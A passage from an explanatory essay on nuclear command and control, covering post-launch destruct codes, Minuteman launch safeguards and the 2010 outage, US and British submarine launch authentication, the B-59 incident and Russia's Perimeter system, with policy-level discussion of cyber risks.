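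Frankel took this fear seriously and proposed several defences:

| How an enemy might get the command | Frankel's defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guess it | The missile accepts very few tries | Very little |
| Intercept a new code on its way to the control centre | Encrypt each code with a random key | An intruder in the computers at either end |
| Steal codes from a command centre | Store them in several places and split each code | Insiders who work together |
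| Obtain them despite all this | A second command permanently switches off the destruct mechanism | The second command may not arrive |

With a code of 32 binary digits, 100 guesses would have about a one in 43 million chance of success. Frankel considered espionage a more serious risk than guessing. Partly for that reason, he proposed as the last defence that leaders who had irrevocably decided to fight would switch off the destruct mechanism, making a stolen code useless.

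Frankel concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical basis for rejecting the idea on security grounds. He makes a convincing case that guessing a code is not a serious risk, and using separate codes would make it hard to steal enough of them to disarm a whole force. But if hundreds of missiles had the same type of receiver, a hidden flaw in it could expose all of them even if no code were stolen. Allen and Levin acknowledge that their version depends on chips and software that nobody has tampered with. Formal verification could help with the software but not with a corrupt chip.

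Someone with stolen destruct codes could cripple a retaliatory strike from a distance, whereas someone with a stolen PAL code still has to reach the weapon. If an enemy had the destruct codes secretly, the owner could go on trusting a deterrent that the enemy can disable, which is the situation Lindsay considers most dangerous. The case for a destruct command is therefore strongest for a state that has other weapons to fall back on.

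A destruct command might appeal to navies more than locks do. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders strongly opposed PALs but somewhat preferred a destruct mechanism if they had to choose. This mechanism would leave a commander free to fire while allowing someone else to reverse the action.

For land-based missiles, a destruct command would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether a warning was false. Frankel thought this would make a threat to launch on warning more credible. It might also make leaders more willing to launch, because they would expect to be able to change their minds. That expectation would be dangerous if the intruder who had falsified the warning could also block the destruct command.

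## Minuteman missiles and their underground launch crews

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III nuclear missiles in underground silos on the Great Plains. Nobody works in a silo except during maintenance. The officers who would launch the missiles sit in bunkers miles away and command them over buried cables. A crew in an aircraft can take over by radio. The officers in the bunkers cannot pull a circuit breaker as a bomber crew could, because they have no physical access to the missiles. But several crews monitor each missile, and one crew can stop a launch that another has started.

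### Five centres and fifty missiles

A Minuteman squadron has fifty missiles and five launch control centres, each directly responsible for ten missiles. According to the website Nuclear Companion, each missile is at least three miles from the next one and from its centre. Every centre can also reach the squadron's other forty missiles, so another crew can take over if one centre fails.

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts. Both people must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), two qualified officers must be on duty in each launch centre, and both must authenticate an order before acting on it. One may sleep, but not while the materials for checking orders are out of their locked container, or when somebody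 may have compromised a code. Both must stay awake when they have a visitor. The rules exempt a few senior commanders, but only if they do not know the current unlocking codes and have never seen the Air Force's studies of how an unauthorised launch might happen. The Air Force carries out these studies to find and remove weaknesses.

To launch a missile, a crew first enables it with a code. An officer quoted in Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* compares this to cocking a gun. The code makes the missile ready to launch but does not unlock the warhead, so it is not a permissive action link. The two officers must then turn a key and three other switches at the same time. At Delta One, a former launch centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the key switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. Turning the switches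 sends only a "launch vote", and a prompt launch needs votes from two crews, or from one crew and an aircraft.

### What one bad centre could do

Two disloyal officers in one launch centre, or an intruder controlling their consoles, could not launch a missile immediately. Launch crews do not hold all the codes they would need, according to Borja, who studied the computer security of the missile force. Even with the codes, they would have only a single vote, and the missile would wait at least 30 minutes. Any other crew that saw the unauthorised command would have to cancel it immediately, which the Air Force calls inhibiting the launch.

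The delay gives other centres time to cancel a lone vote. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote that the missile would otherwise accept the command. The designers presumably wanted one surviving centre to be able to retaliate after an attack had destroyed the other four. An officer says in Wiese's article that "One crew can't launch by themselves", but this is true only while another centre can intervene.

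The safety rules normally require that at least two centres can monitor and inhibit each missile. If only one can, the Air Force must either switch to special procedures that require both officers to stay awake or send people to the silo to lock the missile's safety switch by hand.

| What a bad centre might attempt | Half of the requirement at risk | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a missile | Never | Codes the crew lacks, the delay, and other centres' power to inhibit |
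| Stop a genuine launch | Always | Other centres can jointly override it |
| Change a missile's target | Both | Crews must halt any unauthorised change they detect |
| Disrupt shared communications | Both | An aircraft can still launch the missiles, but crews may be unable to inhibit a launch |

In peacetime the Air Force aims its missiles at open ocean, which would limit the harm from an accidental launch. This offers little protection against a deliberate launch because, according to Blair, a disloyal crew or an intruder could change the target with a few keystrokes.

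A hypothetical calculation shows how much the second vote helps. If each of the five centres has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 1 in 200. If the compromises are independent, the chance that two are compromised is only about 1 in 100,000, because there are ten possible pairs and each has a one in a million chance. But the centres use the same kind of equipment, so one corrupt update could reach all five. If the chance of that is even 1 in 10,000, it is ten times as likely as two separate compromises.

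### The night of 23 October 2010

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, the 319th Missile Squadron at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with all fifty of its missiles, a ninth of the land-based force at the time. The outage lasted about 45 minutes. Investigators traced it to a loose circuit card, and officials reported no sign of hacking or sabotage.

In 2017, VICE News reconstructed the outage from Air Force records that a campaign group had obtained. About ten hours beforehand, a maintenance worker had installed a new card in a launch centre's computer. The card came loose by a sixteenth of an inch, either from vibration or because the worker had not inserted it properly.

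The five centres normally take turns on a shared channel to check on the missiles. The loose card disrupted this order, so the messages collided. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The squadron had four spare centres in case one stopped transmitting, but they were no help when one kept transmitting out of turn.

The crews' screens showed every silo as "down". One officer told a command centre that they had "no idea what's happening right now". Security cameras showed the missiles were still in place, according to Borja. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) reported that the Air Force also sent troops to inspect the silos, and that they found no damage.

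Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) said that backup systems could have fired the missiles. Nobody activated them because the country was not on high alert. One backup was the launch aircraft, which can command the missiles by radio. The outage therefore weakened the "always" half of the requirement but did not defeat it, even though the squadron's own crews could not have launched. It weakened the "never" half more, because the crews could no longer inhibit a launch and the public accounts mention no backup for that.

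John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called the outage "a big deal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 300 shifts, he had seen a crew lose contact with a single missile three or four times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* replied that the outage had never affected national security. Both can be right, since the country could still deter an attack with the rest of its arsenal, yet one card should not be able to cut off fifty missiles.

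Problems with the same kind of computer had briefly cut off a whole squadron twice before, in June and August 1998. Investigators then recommended changes to the way workers installed the cards. According to the 2010 report, which Borja quotes, some of these recommendations "were never implemented" and might have prevented or shortened the new outage. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on updated software, equipment to detect a jammed channel, and parts to keep the cards in place.

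### Blair's concern and the Air Force's reply

In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, published weeks after the outage, Blair argued that the greater danger was that for 45 minutes the crews could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised launch. The political debate had focused on whether the United States could still have fought a nuclear war. A disloyal crew might have sent a launch command just before the outage, or an outsider might have sent one during it through the cables or radio receivers. Security teams can pin a missile so that it cannot launch, but Blair thought they could not have reached all fifty within 30 minutes.

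He called this a remote, worst-case scenario and accepted that an intruder would still have needed valid codes. But he did not think the codes gave complete protection, because in 1993 a code custodian's mistake had given unauthorised people aboard an airborne command post access to a code book.

Pentagon officials said in 2010 that the missiles could not have launched accidentally. This did not address Blair's fear of a deliberate launch. Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, then the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear deterrence, told VICE News in 2017 that there were "many different levels of safeguards" and that he was not concerned about hacking, but he would not discuss specifics.

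The radio receivers are the hardest part to judge. In normal operation, the ground crews hold the missiles back from obeying the launch aircraft. Borja argues that the crews lost this hold during the outage, so the missiles could have responded if someone had successfully imitated the aircraft's command. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* reports that crews renew the hold every six hours, which suggests that a 45-minute outage would usually have been too short for it to expire. Either way, the missiles do not launch merely because the crews have gone silent. Blair was right that the outage removed an important safeguard, but an intruder would still have needed a valid launch code.

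President Barack Obama ordered a further inquiry into whether hackers could launch American missiles. The 88-page report, called "Red Domino", was finished in December 2011 and was still classified when Borja wrote in 2019. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, a 2017 New York Times article that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Blair said that investigators had found deficiencies, including internet connections to the silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems and disabled the missiles for days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the report. The flaw Blair described would have threatened the "always" half of the requirement, since it would have disabled missiles instead of launching them.

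### What old equipment protects against

Air Force officers have long treated the system's age and isolation as a defence. One told Wiese that the missile complex was "off the grid" and that nobody could hack in, and another spoke of "protection through antiquity". This view has some merit, because attackers on the internet cannot directly reach a computer that isn't connected to it, and most modern malware will not run on a machine from the 1970s. Floppy disks also hold so little data that hostile code is harder to hide among other files.

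But the missiles have radio receivers, so they are not cut off from every outside signal. Removable media can also carry malware into isolated systems, as at Creech. Borja notes that a worm reached secret and top-secret Pentagon networks in 2008, probably on a USB stick, and that criminals were already spreading ransomware by floppy disk in 1989. Old systems also rarely stay as designed. Military testers examined some that were widely believed to be safe and found later updates that could let an attacker in.

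Isolation does not prevent wear or clumsy maintenance, as the loose card showed. Spare parts also become scarce. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that a command system that still used eight-inch floppy disks cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because of that scarcity.

New equipment had problems too. In 2018 the GAO reported that testers had easily taken control of new weapon systems because of basic faults such as poor password management and unencrypted communications. The GAO did not name the weapons, but news reports later confirmed that they included nuclear systems. The GAO also warned that security is harder and more expensive to add late in development than at the start. These findings are now eight years old and do not show how secure any particular missile is today, but the warning about adding security late applies directly to Minuteman's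 replacement.

### Digital links and commercial parts

In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published *On the Precipice*, a report on the wider modernisation. Hays (2026) describes many parts of NC3 as analogue systems that are only now becoming digital. He expects faster and more resilient communications, but also new weaknesses in software, radio links and supply chains. He regards AI as both the greatest opportunity and the greatest challenge. The head of Strategic Command formally leads the NC3 enterprise, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations. It may therefore be unclear which organisation is responsible for a gap between two systems.

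Government Executive's *As America's Nukes and Sensors Get More Connected* points out that sensors that share more data can help prevent false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. But those links also give intruders more routes in, so a Pentagon advisory report recommended in 2017 that new nuclear weapons not be "networked by default". This rule is sensible because it makes designers justify each connection by what it adds to warning or control.

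Digital equipment can also fail without being attacked. In tests in 2015, new satellite terminals for nuclear emergency messages failed to receive some messages and corrupted others. Commercial components need frequent updates, but the Air Force plans missile maintenance weeks or months ahead, so known flaws can go unpatched for a long time. This delay becomes more dangerous as AI finds flaws faster.

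Andrew Futter, a British expert on nuclear cybersecurity, told VICE News that repairs might no longer be as simple as pushing a card back into place. He also feared that future staff would not understand their systems well enough to recognise a false report.

### Sentinel

The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman with a new missile, Sentinel, and to rebuild much of the ground equipment. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) describes hardened underground links for the new system, so cables will remain important. The Air Force may also buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026).

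Sentinel lost its approval for full development during a review of its rising costs. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the Pentagon was close to restoring that approval. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force has assembled an inert missile and plans the first test flight for 2027. In February, the GAO had given March 2028 as the date for that flight. The Air Force expects Sentinel to enter service in the early 2030s.

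Software is one of the main uncertainties. In February 2026 the GAO found that the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design or the measures for tracking its development, and were replanning the delivery schedule. According to the report, as quoted in the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), programme officials doubted whether the contractor could finish the software in time. Because the design is unfinished, engineers can still make the software more secure by isolating and verifying its critical parts, as they did on the Little Bird helicopter, but a late programme will be under pressure to skip that work.

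Minuteman may have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. According to the Arms Control Association, Air Force officials are confident that it can, but they do not know how well the ageing ground electronics will hold up. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) found that the Air Force had no plan for managing the risks of running the old missile while introducing the new one. The Air Force agreed to write a plan and aimed to finish it in 2026.

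The overlap also poses a security risk. Borja cites software experts who warn that attackers can use new devices to get into the older networks they are connected to. If the Air Force links Sentinel's equipment to Minuteman's during the changeover, it could expose the old system to intruders its designers never had to consider.

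## Missile submarines and the crews that decide with little contact

A missile submarine on patrol listens for orders but almost never replies, because a transmission could reveal its position. Its crew are the last people who can catch a false order, and after an attack on their country they may be the only people left to decide anything. The American and British navies use the same missile, the Trident II, but only American crews need a code from ashore to launch it.

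### The American code

Launch orders can reach a submerged submarine by very low frequency radio, which penetrates about 20 metres of seawater. The submarine picks up the signal with a long trailing antenna. The channel carries about 450 words a minute, according to *Hacking UK Trident* (Abaimov and Ingram, 2017), a report for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank. That is enough for an American launch order, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at about 150 characters.

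Mel Lyman, a retired US Navy captain, explains the American procedure for handling a launch order in *Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League article correcting the film of that name. The crew check that the message has exactly the right format and makes sense in the circumstances. They also compare part of it with a sealed code that two people guard together. The captain and the executive officer, the second in command, then announce the order over separate systems, and the weapons crew act only if they hear both. The launch itself reportedly needs four officers and takes about 15 minutes.

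For most of the Cold War, the submarine carried everything its crew needed to launch its missiles. The submarine force argued that a lock was unnecessary because a launch involved so many people. In 1992, a government commission on nuclear safeguards recommended locking up an essential part of the launch system, and the Navy chose the captain's key. Since 1 October 1997, the key has been in a safe that the crew cannot open until they receive a launch order, which lets them work out the combination. The safe has two locks and either one opens it, so a broken lock should not prevent a genuine launch.

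Abaimov and Ingram call this device a permissive action link (PAL), but a PAL locks each weapon, while this device locks one part of the submarine's equipment. The commission recommended it, but not for fear of a mutinous crew, an idea it rejected. Lyman says the main benefit is stronger evidence that an order is real. Separate organisations create the sealed code and the combination and distribute them by separate routes, so an impostor would need to obtain both. Only the top command centres hold both, and the checks are less independent there.

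The second code also helps if an intruder gets into the radio system. According to Abaimov and Ingram, a Pentagon review in the mid-1990s found a flaw that might have let hackers broadcast false launch orders to submarines. The Navy responded with elaborate new instructions for checking orders. With these checks, an intruder who controlled a transmitter would still lack the codes needed to convince a crew that an order was real.

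### The British crew

John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the British defence ministry, describes his country's system in *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019). Only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis the prime minister can name deputies to take over if he or she dies. At least two people handle the order at every stage. According to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, officers ashore authenticate the order in pairs, with codes from two safes that Royal Marines watch by camera.

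On the submarine, two officers authenticate the message and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. Neither is the captain, so the captain alone cannot declare that an order has arrived. HMS Vanguard also has a launch key, according to The Japan Times (2025), but nothing aboard requires an unlock code from ashore.

| | American submarine | British submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a launch | The president | The prime minister or a nominated deputy |
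| What the crew lack until an order arrives | The combination to the safe holding the captain's key | Nothing they physically need |
| Time to launch | About 15 minutes after the order | Normally several days' notice |
| What happens if all contact ends | The key stays locked up | The captain may eventually open the prime minister's letter |

The American safe strengthens the "never" half of the always/never requirement but somewhat weakens the "always" half. If an attack destroyed every means of sending the combination, a surviving submarine could not fire its missiles. Britain is small enough that one heavy attack might kill the prime minister and the deputies and destroy the communications, so its navy has accepted the opposite risk, that a crew could launch without authorization.

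Naval Gazing (2026), a blog on naval affairs, considers the risk of an unauthorized launch tiny, because several officers would have to conspire and other members of the crew would almost certainly interfere. This is a good reason to think a conspiracy would fail, but a weaker reason to rule out an honest mistake that the whole crew shares.

Britain's slower peacetime routine gives the crew more chance to catch such a mistake. The navy has kept its missiles untargeted since 1994, so an order to fire at once would look strange unless a crisis had already led the prime minister to raise the submarine's readiness. Nobody can redirect or destroy a missile after launch, and a message cancelling the order might not arrive before then. Gower says advisers would therefore urge a prime minister who had doubts to delay the order until the last safe moment.

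### Letters of last resort

Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the captains of Britain's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. Before opening it, the captain must complete a long series of checks, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

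The options for a prime minister's letter to submarine captains are said to include telling them to retaliate, join the US Navy, sail to Australia or use their own judgement. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that in July 2026, as Andy Burnham was replacing Starmer, the defence ministry said it had no documents about these options. The ministry added that the Cabinet Office administers the letters and that nobody keeps the old ones.

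Hackers cannot alter a handwritten letter in a submarine's safe, but they might cause the loss of communications that leads a captain to consider opening it. A broken antenna might do the same. The checks made before opening the letter therefore need to draw on sources that would not all fail together. A civilian broadcast is useful because it does not depend on the military network, but a single fault aboard could prevent the crew from receiving both civilian and military signals.

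Having time is a further protection, because an undetected submarine, unlike missiles in silos, loses little by waiting days to see whether contact returns.

### An order that is genuine but wrong

Authentication lets a crew confirm who sent an order, but not whether it was justified. Robert Forsyth served as an officer on Britain's earlier Polaris missile submarines. In a comment on Gower's essay, he wrote that his submarine's captain and second in command, of whom he was one, had privately agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack.

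Forsyth argues that the law of war makes a captain responsible for judging an order. But a captain on patrol cannot ask why the prime minister gave it and may not know the targets. Gower replied that the agreement was insubordination and had left a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security.

The agreement could have stopped an authentic order based on a false warning, which no code can do. But it could also have stopped a justified order if news of the attack had not reached the submarine. American crews face a milder version of this problem when they judge whether an order makes sense in the circumstances, because they have little outside information to check it against. A crew's judgement is most valuable when something has gone wrong at headquarters, but the crew may also know least at that point.

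### Malware that comes aboard in port

British officials have often cited isolation as a defence against hackers. In 2015 Lord West, a former head of the navy, asked a minister to confirm that Trident's firing chain was still air-gapped (physically separate from other networks) and "therefore invulnerable to cyberattack". The minister promised to write to him and said the government could protect the deterrent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyberattack* (2015).

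Abaimov and Ingram accept that the submarines have no internet connection on patrol and that very low frequency radio is too slow to deliver malware, but they point out that a submarine spends only 30 to 45% of its time at sea. Malware that came aboard in a new component or a software update could stay inactive until a particular event, such as a launch order. Stuxnet reached isolated computers in Iran on removable drives.

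The report assumes that only a state, or a group with similar resources, could carry out such an operation. It also cites a junior crew member who alleged in 2015 that he and others often boarded without anyone checking their bags. If he was right, the isolation depended on routines that people did not always follow.

Some features of the submarine limit what malware could do. The crew's recreational computers, the systems that run the vessel and the missile controls are on separate networks. The launch trigger is a mechanical device modelled on a Colt revolver, so a false computer signal cannot pull it. But software handles the order before the trigger is pulled, and it controls the missile afterwards. Abaimov and Ingram consider an unauthorised launch highly unlikely. A more plausible danger is malware that makes a missile fail or miss, which would threaten the "always" half of the requirement.

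Britain draws its missiles from a pool in the US state of Georgia that it shares with the US Navy, and American contractors maintain them. A corrupted part or update could therefore cause failures in both fleets, even if each navy guards its own submarines well.

The evidence that anyone has used malware to sabotage a submarine's missiles is very weak. A British Trident missile malfunctioned in a test in June 2016, and Abaimov and Ingram note that malware could have produced the same result. They add that there is no strong evidence either way, and an ordinary fault in an old or new component would explain the failure just as well.

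According to BASIC's report, a system derived from Windows 2000 and Windows XP manages the submarines' tactical information and torpedoes, while separate electronics control the missiles. BASIC published the report weeks after the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals, many of which used Windows XP. Forces News reported less precisely, in *Britain's Trident Subs Vulnerable To Catastrophic Cyberattacks*, that the submarines used the same software as the hospitals.

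The government's public replies answered only part of the argument. In May 2017 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, said that the submarines "operate in isolation when they are out on patrol" and that the deterrent was fully protected, according to The Independent. In July, after BASIC's report, he told Parliament that the ministry continually assessed the fleet but would not disclose details of its systems (Parallel Parliament's *Trident* (2017)). In an earlier answer, the government had described isolation as one contribution to the submarines' cyber resilience and mentioned technical, organisational, procedural and physical measures across defence (Parallel Parliament's *Trident*). That answer is more convincing than Lord West's position, but outsiders cannot check how well the measures cover suppliers and dockyards.

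Gower, writing two years after BASIC, says that the navy tests the radio links almost continuously and that in more than 50 years they have never failed to deliver a test firing message. This is good evidence of ordinary reliability, but weaker evidence against malware designed to respond only to a real order, because the drills deliberately use different encryption and dummy data.

More recent work supports BASIC's general concern but does not show that any submarine is compromised. Afina and colleagues warned in 2020 that states may neglect threats to systems they believe are immune. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists expected modernisation to make American nuclear communications more vulnerable. Britain could build better protection into its new Dreadnought submarines, due in the early 2030s. But work on the first one began in 2016, so some of its computer technology may be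 old by the time the submarine goes on patrol.

### The Soviet submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, left the Kola Peninsula for the waters around Cuba. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships tracked one of them, B-59, and signalled to it with practice depth charges. B-59 surfaced that evening. The ships' logs document all of this. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), the US Navy did not know that the submarines it was forcing to the surface carried nuclear weapons.

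The evidence for the near-launch comes from recollections that became public more than thirty years later. The Soviet commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962. In 1995 a Russian journalist published an account based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who had led B-59's radio intercept unit. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, later gathered other accounts, including a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded another of the four submarines.

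According to Ketov, B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up to the conning tower, met aggressive American action and thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

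Ketov was not aboard B-59, and Orlov did not see the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but his only known public account, at a conference in 1997, was guarded. He described searchlights and aircraft that passed 20 to 30 metres overhead and fired more than 300 cannon shells. He said that the captain was blinded and could not understand what was happening. He added that the captain might have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine or around it.

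Arkhipov presented this as something that could have happened and did not mention his own part. He had reason to be discreet, since he regarded the 1995 article as an attack on the Soviet armed forces. Together, the accounts make it likely that Savitsky gave the order and that Arkhipov helped stop it, but how close the crew came to firing is much less certain.

Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, said at a 2002 conference that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. His claim goes further than the evidence, because other people would still have had to prepare and fire the torpedo, and nobody knows how the United States would have responded.

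Arkhipov was able to correct the captain, Savitsky, because he was a senior officer whom Savitsky would listen to and because he stayed where he could see the signals. It was also lucky that the stairway was blocked. If it had been clear, Savitsky might have gone below before Arkhipov could correct him, and once the submarine had dived, neither man could have seen the signals.

Others aboard B-59 prevented a launch that Savitsky had nearly started. Extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on the submarines (National Security Archive, 2012), along with B-59's depleted batteries, made a mistake more likely. A machine would not have been frightened or exhausted, but it could have made the same mistake if its designers had programmed it to treat nearby gunfire and explosions as an attack, and no one like Arkhipov would have been aboard to correct it.

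B-59 also shows that requiring an outside code can guard against a loyal captain's mistake, a use the American commission overlooked when it dismissed the possibility of mutinous crews. If Savitsky's torpedo had needed a code from Moscow, his order could not have led to a nuclear explosion. The comparison with missile submarines is imperfect, because launching a ballistic missile takes longer and involves more people. Even so, an intruder who cut a submarine's communication links and corrupted its sensor data might leave a loyal crew just as confused.

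### A missile submarine with nobody aboard

Operators ashore would have too little contact with a submerged missile submarine to steer it as pilots steer a drone. Without a crew, the submarine would have to be largely autonomous, like Poseidon, but for months instead of days.

The ability to make repairs at sea would be one of the largest losses if a missile submarine had no crew. A British missile submarine has a crew of about 130, and its patrols last several months. When the US Navy designed its key safe, it insisted that the crew still be able to test and maintain the weapon system at sea, and to jettison a missile in an emergency. An uncrewed vessel could carry spare equipment that switches on automatically, but this works only for faults that its designers expected. After any other serious fault, it might have to return to port or call for help.

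Like a bomber crew, a submarine's crew can disconnect a computer that behaves strangely, but they may have longer to investigate it, perhaps hours or days. If they suspect false navigation data, they can check the inertial system's position against the shape of the seabed or small changes in gravity. Software could make the same checks, but an intruder might have altered it. The crew cannot simply switch off the systems that run the reactor or supply their air. An uncrewed submarine would at least have no life-support system to attack.

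Losing the crew's judgement would affect the two navies differently. An uncrewed American submarine could keep its missiles locked until a code arrived from ashore, so a person would still be involved in any launch. Nobody aboard could question an order that made no sense, but the main barrier to an unauthorised launch would remain.

The British system has no such barrier and relies on the crew instead. The captain must decide whether silence means the government has gone, and perhaps follow a letter that reads "use your own judgement". To replace the captain, programmers would have to write a rule for when silence counts as permission to fire. Anyone who could block or imitate the signals the rule depends on might then be able to cause a launch without forging an order.

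## Perimeter and the pull towards automatic retaliation

Britain lets its submarine captains judge when silence from headquarters means that the government has been destroyed. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began building equipment to make that judgement. Their planners feared that a sudden American strike would kill the country's leaders, or cut their links to the missiles, before anyone had ordered retaliation. The system, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, went on combat duty in 1985.

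Outsiders know about Perimeter mainly through three people. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist, had the job of perfecting the system when it was in trouble, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). He later wrote a book, *C3*, to open nuclear command to public discussion. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and American officials confirmed key details. The journalist David Hoffman told its history in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

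### From activation to launch

Put together, their accounts describe five steps:

1. *Activation.* In a crisis, the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. *Signs of attack.* Sensors for ground tremors, radiation and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
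3. *A test of the link.* If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment checks whether the line to the general staff still works. If it does, and no further signs of attack appear for a period that probably lasts between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because surviving leaders can give the order themselves.
4. *The crew.* If the line is dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
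5. *Command rockets.* Rockets that carry radio transmitters take off and broadcast the launch order to the nuclear missiles below them for about 30 minutes.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs a test from 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station, which sent the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches but thought they were part of an ordinary test.

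### How much of it is automatic

Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. The press focused on the automation, and The Independent reported that Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, might have inherited a "Doomsday machine". Hoffman gives the crew a larger role, writing that three officers in a globe-shaped bunker must decide whether to fire the command rockets. He adds that the Soviets had also drawn up a fully automatic version but thought it was crazy.

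Former Soviet officials interviewed for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) disagree about whether retaliation was ever automated. General Varfolomey Korobushin described a system that would launch every missile automatically once somebody had switched it on. Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party on strategic arms, said the Dead Hand was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, also said the design never went into service, and that Korobushin himself had advised against it.

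The most likely explanation is that they were talking about two designs, a fully automatic one that was never built and Perimeter, which has a crew. Blair himself later called Perimeter semi-automatic.

The crew's orders matter more than the label "human in the loop", which applies whether or not the crew may refuse to launch, since the command rockets do not launch until somebody acts. Officers who may refuse can check whether a launch makes sense, but officers who must proceed whenever the equipment indicates that the conditions hold add very little scrutiny. A government could call both arrangements "human control", a term that states have yet to define clearly, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025).

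According to Blair, the missiles, including those on trucks, act on the broadcast order directly, without their local crews. If so, the handful of officers in the bunker would be the only human check on a large part of the Russian force, which is the concentration of control that Torges warns about.

Little is known about the present system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was operational. In 2018 a former chief of staff of those forces warned that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. In 2025 former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand on social media, and Donald Trump announced that in response he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. None of these statements describes the sensors or software now in use.

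### What an intruder would have to falsify

Perimeter launches only if all its conditions are met at the same time. This protects the "never" half of the always/never requirement, because an intruder could not cause a launch by falsifying just one condition.

| Condition | What could satisfy it without a nuclear attack | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Leaders believe a false warning, or an impostor forges the message | The partial unlock code |
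| Signs of an explosion | An accidental explosion, or false data in the computer that combines the readings | Sensors that work on different physical principles |
| Silence from the general staff | Jamming, sabotage or an ordinary fault | Any link that still works |
| Action by the crew | The crew believe the other three | Their judgement, and whatever else they can find out |

A loss of communication is the easiest of these conditions to produce. In 2010, one loose circuit card cut off communication with fifty American missiles. The sensors are harder to deceive, unless someone has corrupted the equipment that compares their readings. If all the readings pass through one computer, a single intrusion there could make both the seismic and radiation data indicate an explosion that never happened. Mathematically verifying the program would not protect against this.

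The conditions are also less independent than they look. A real explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, might set off the sensors and cut the line to the general staff at once. And activation is most likely in the kind of crisis that makes false warnings most dangerous.

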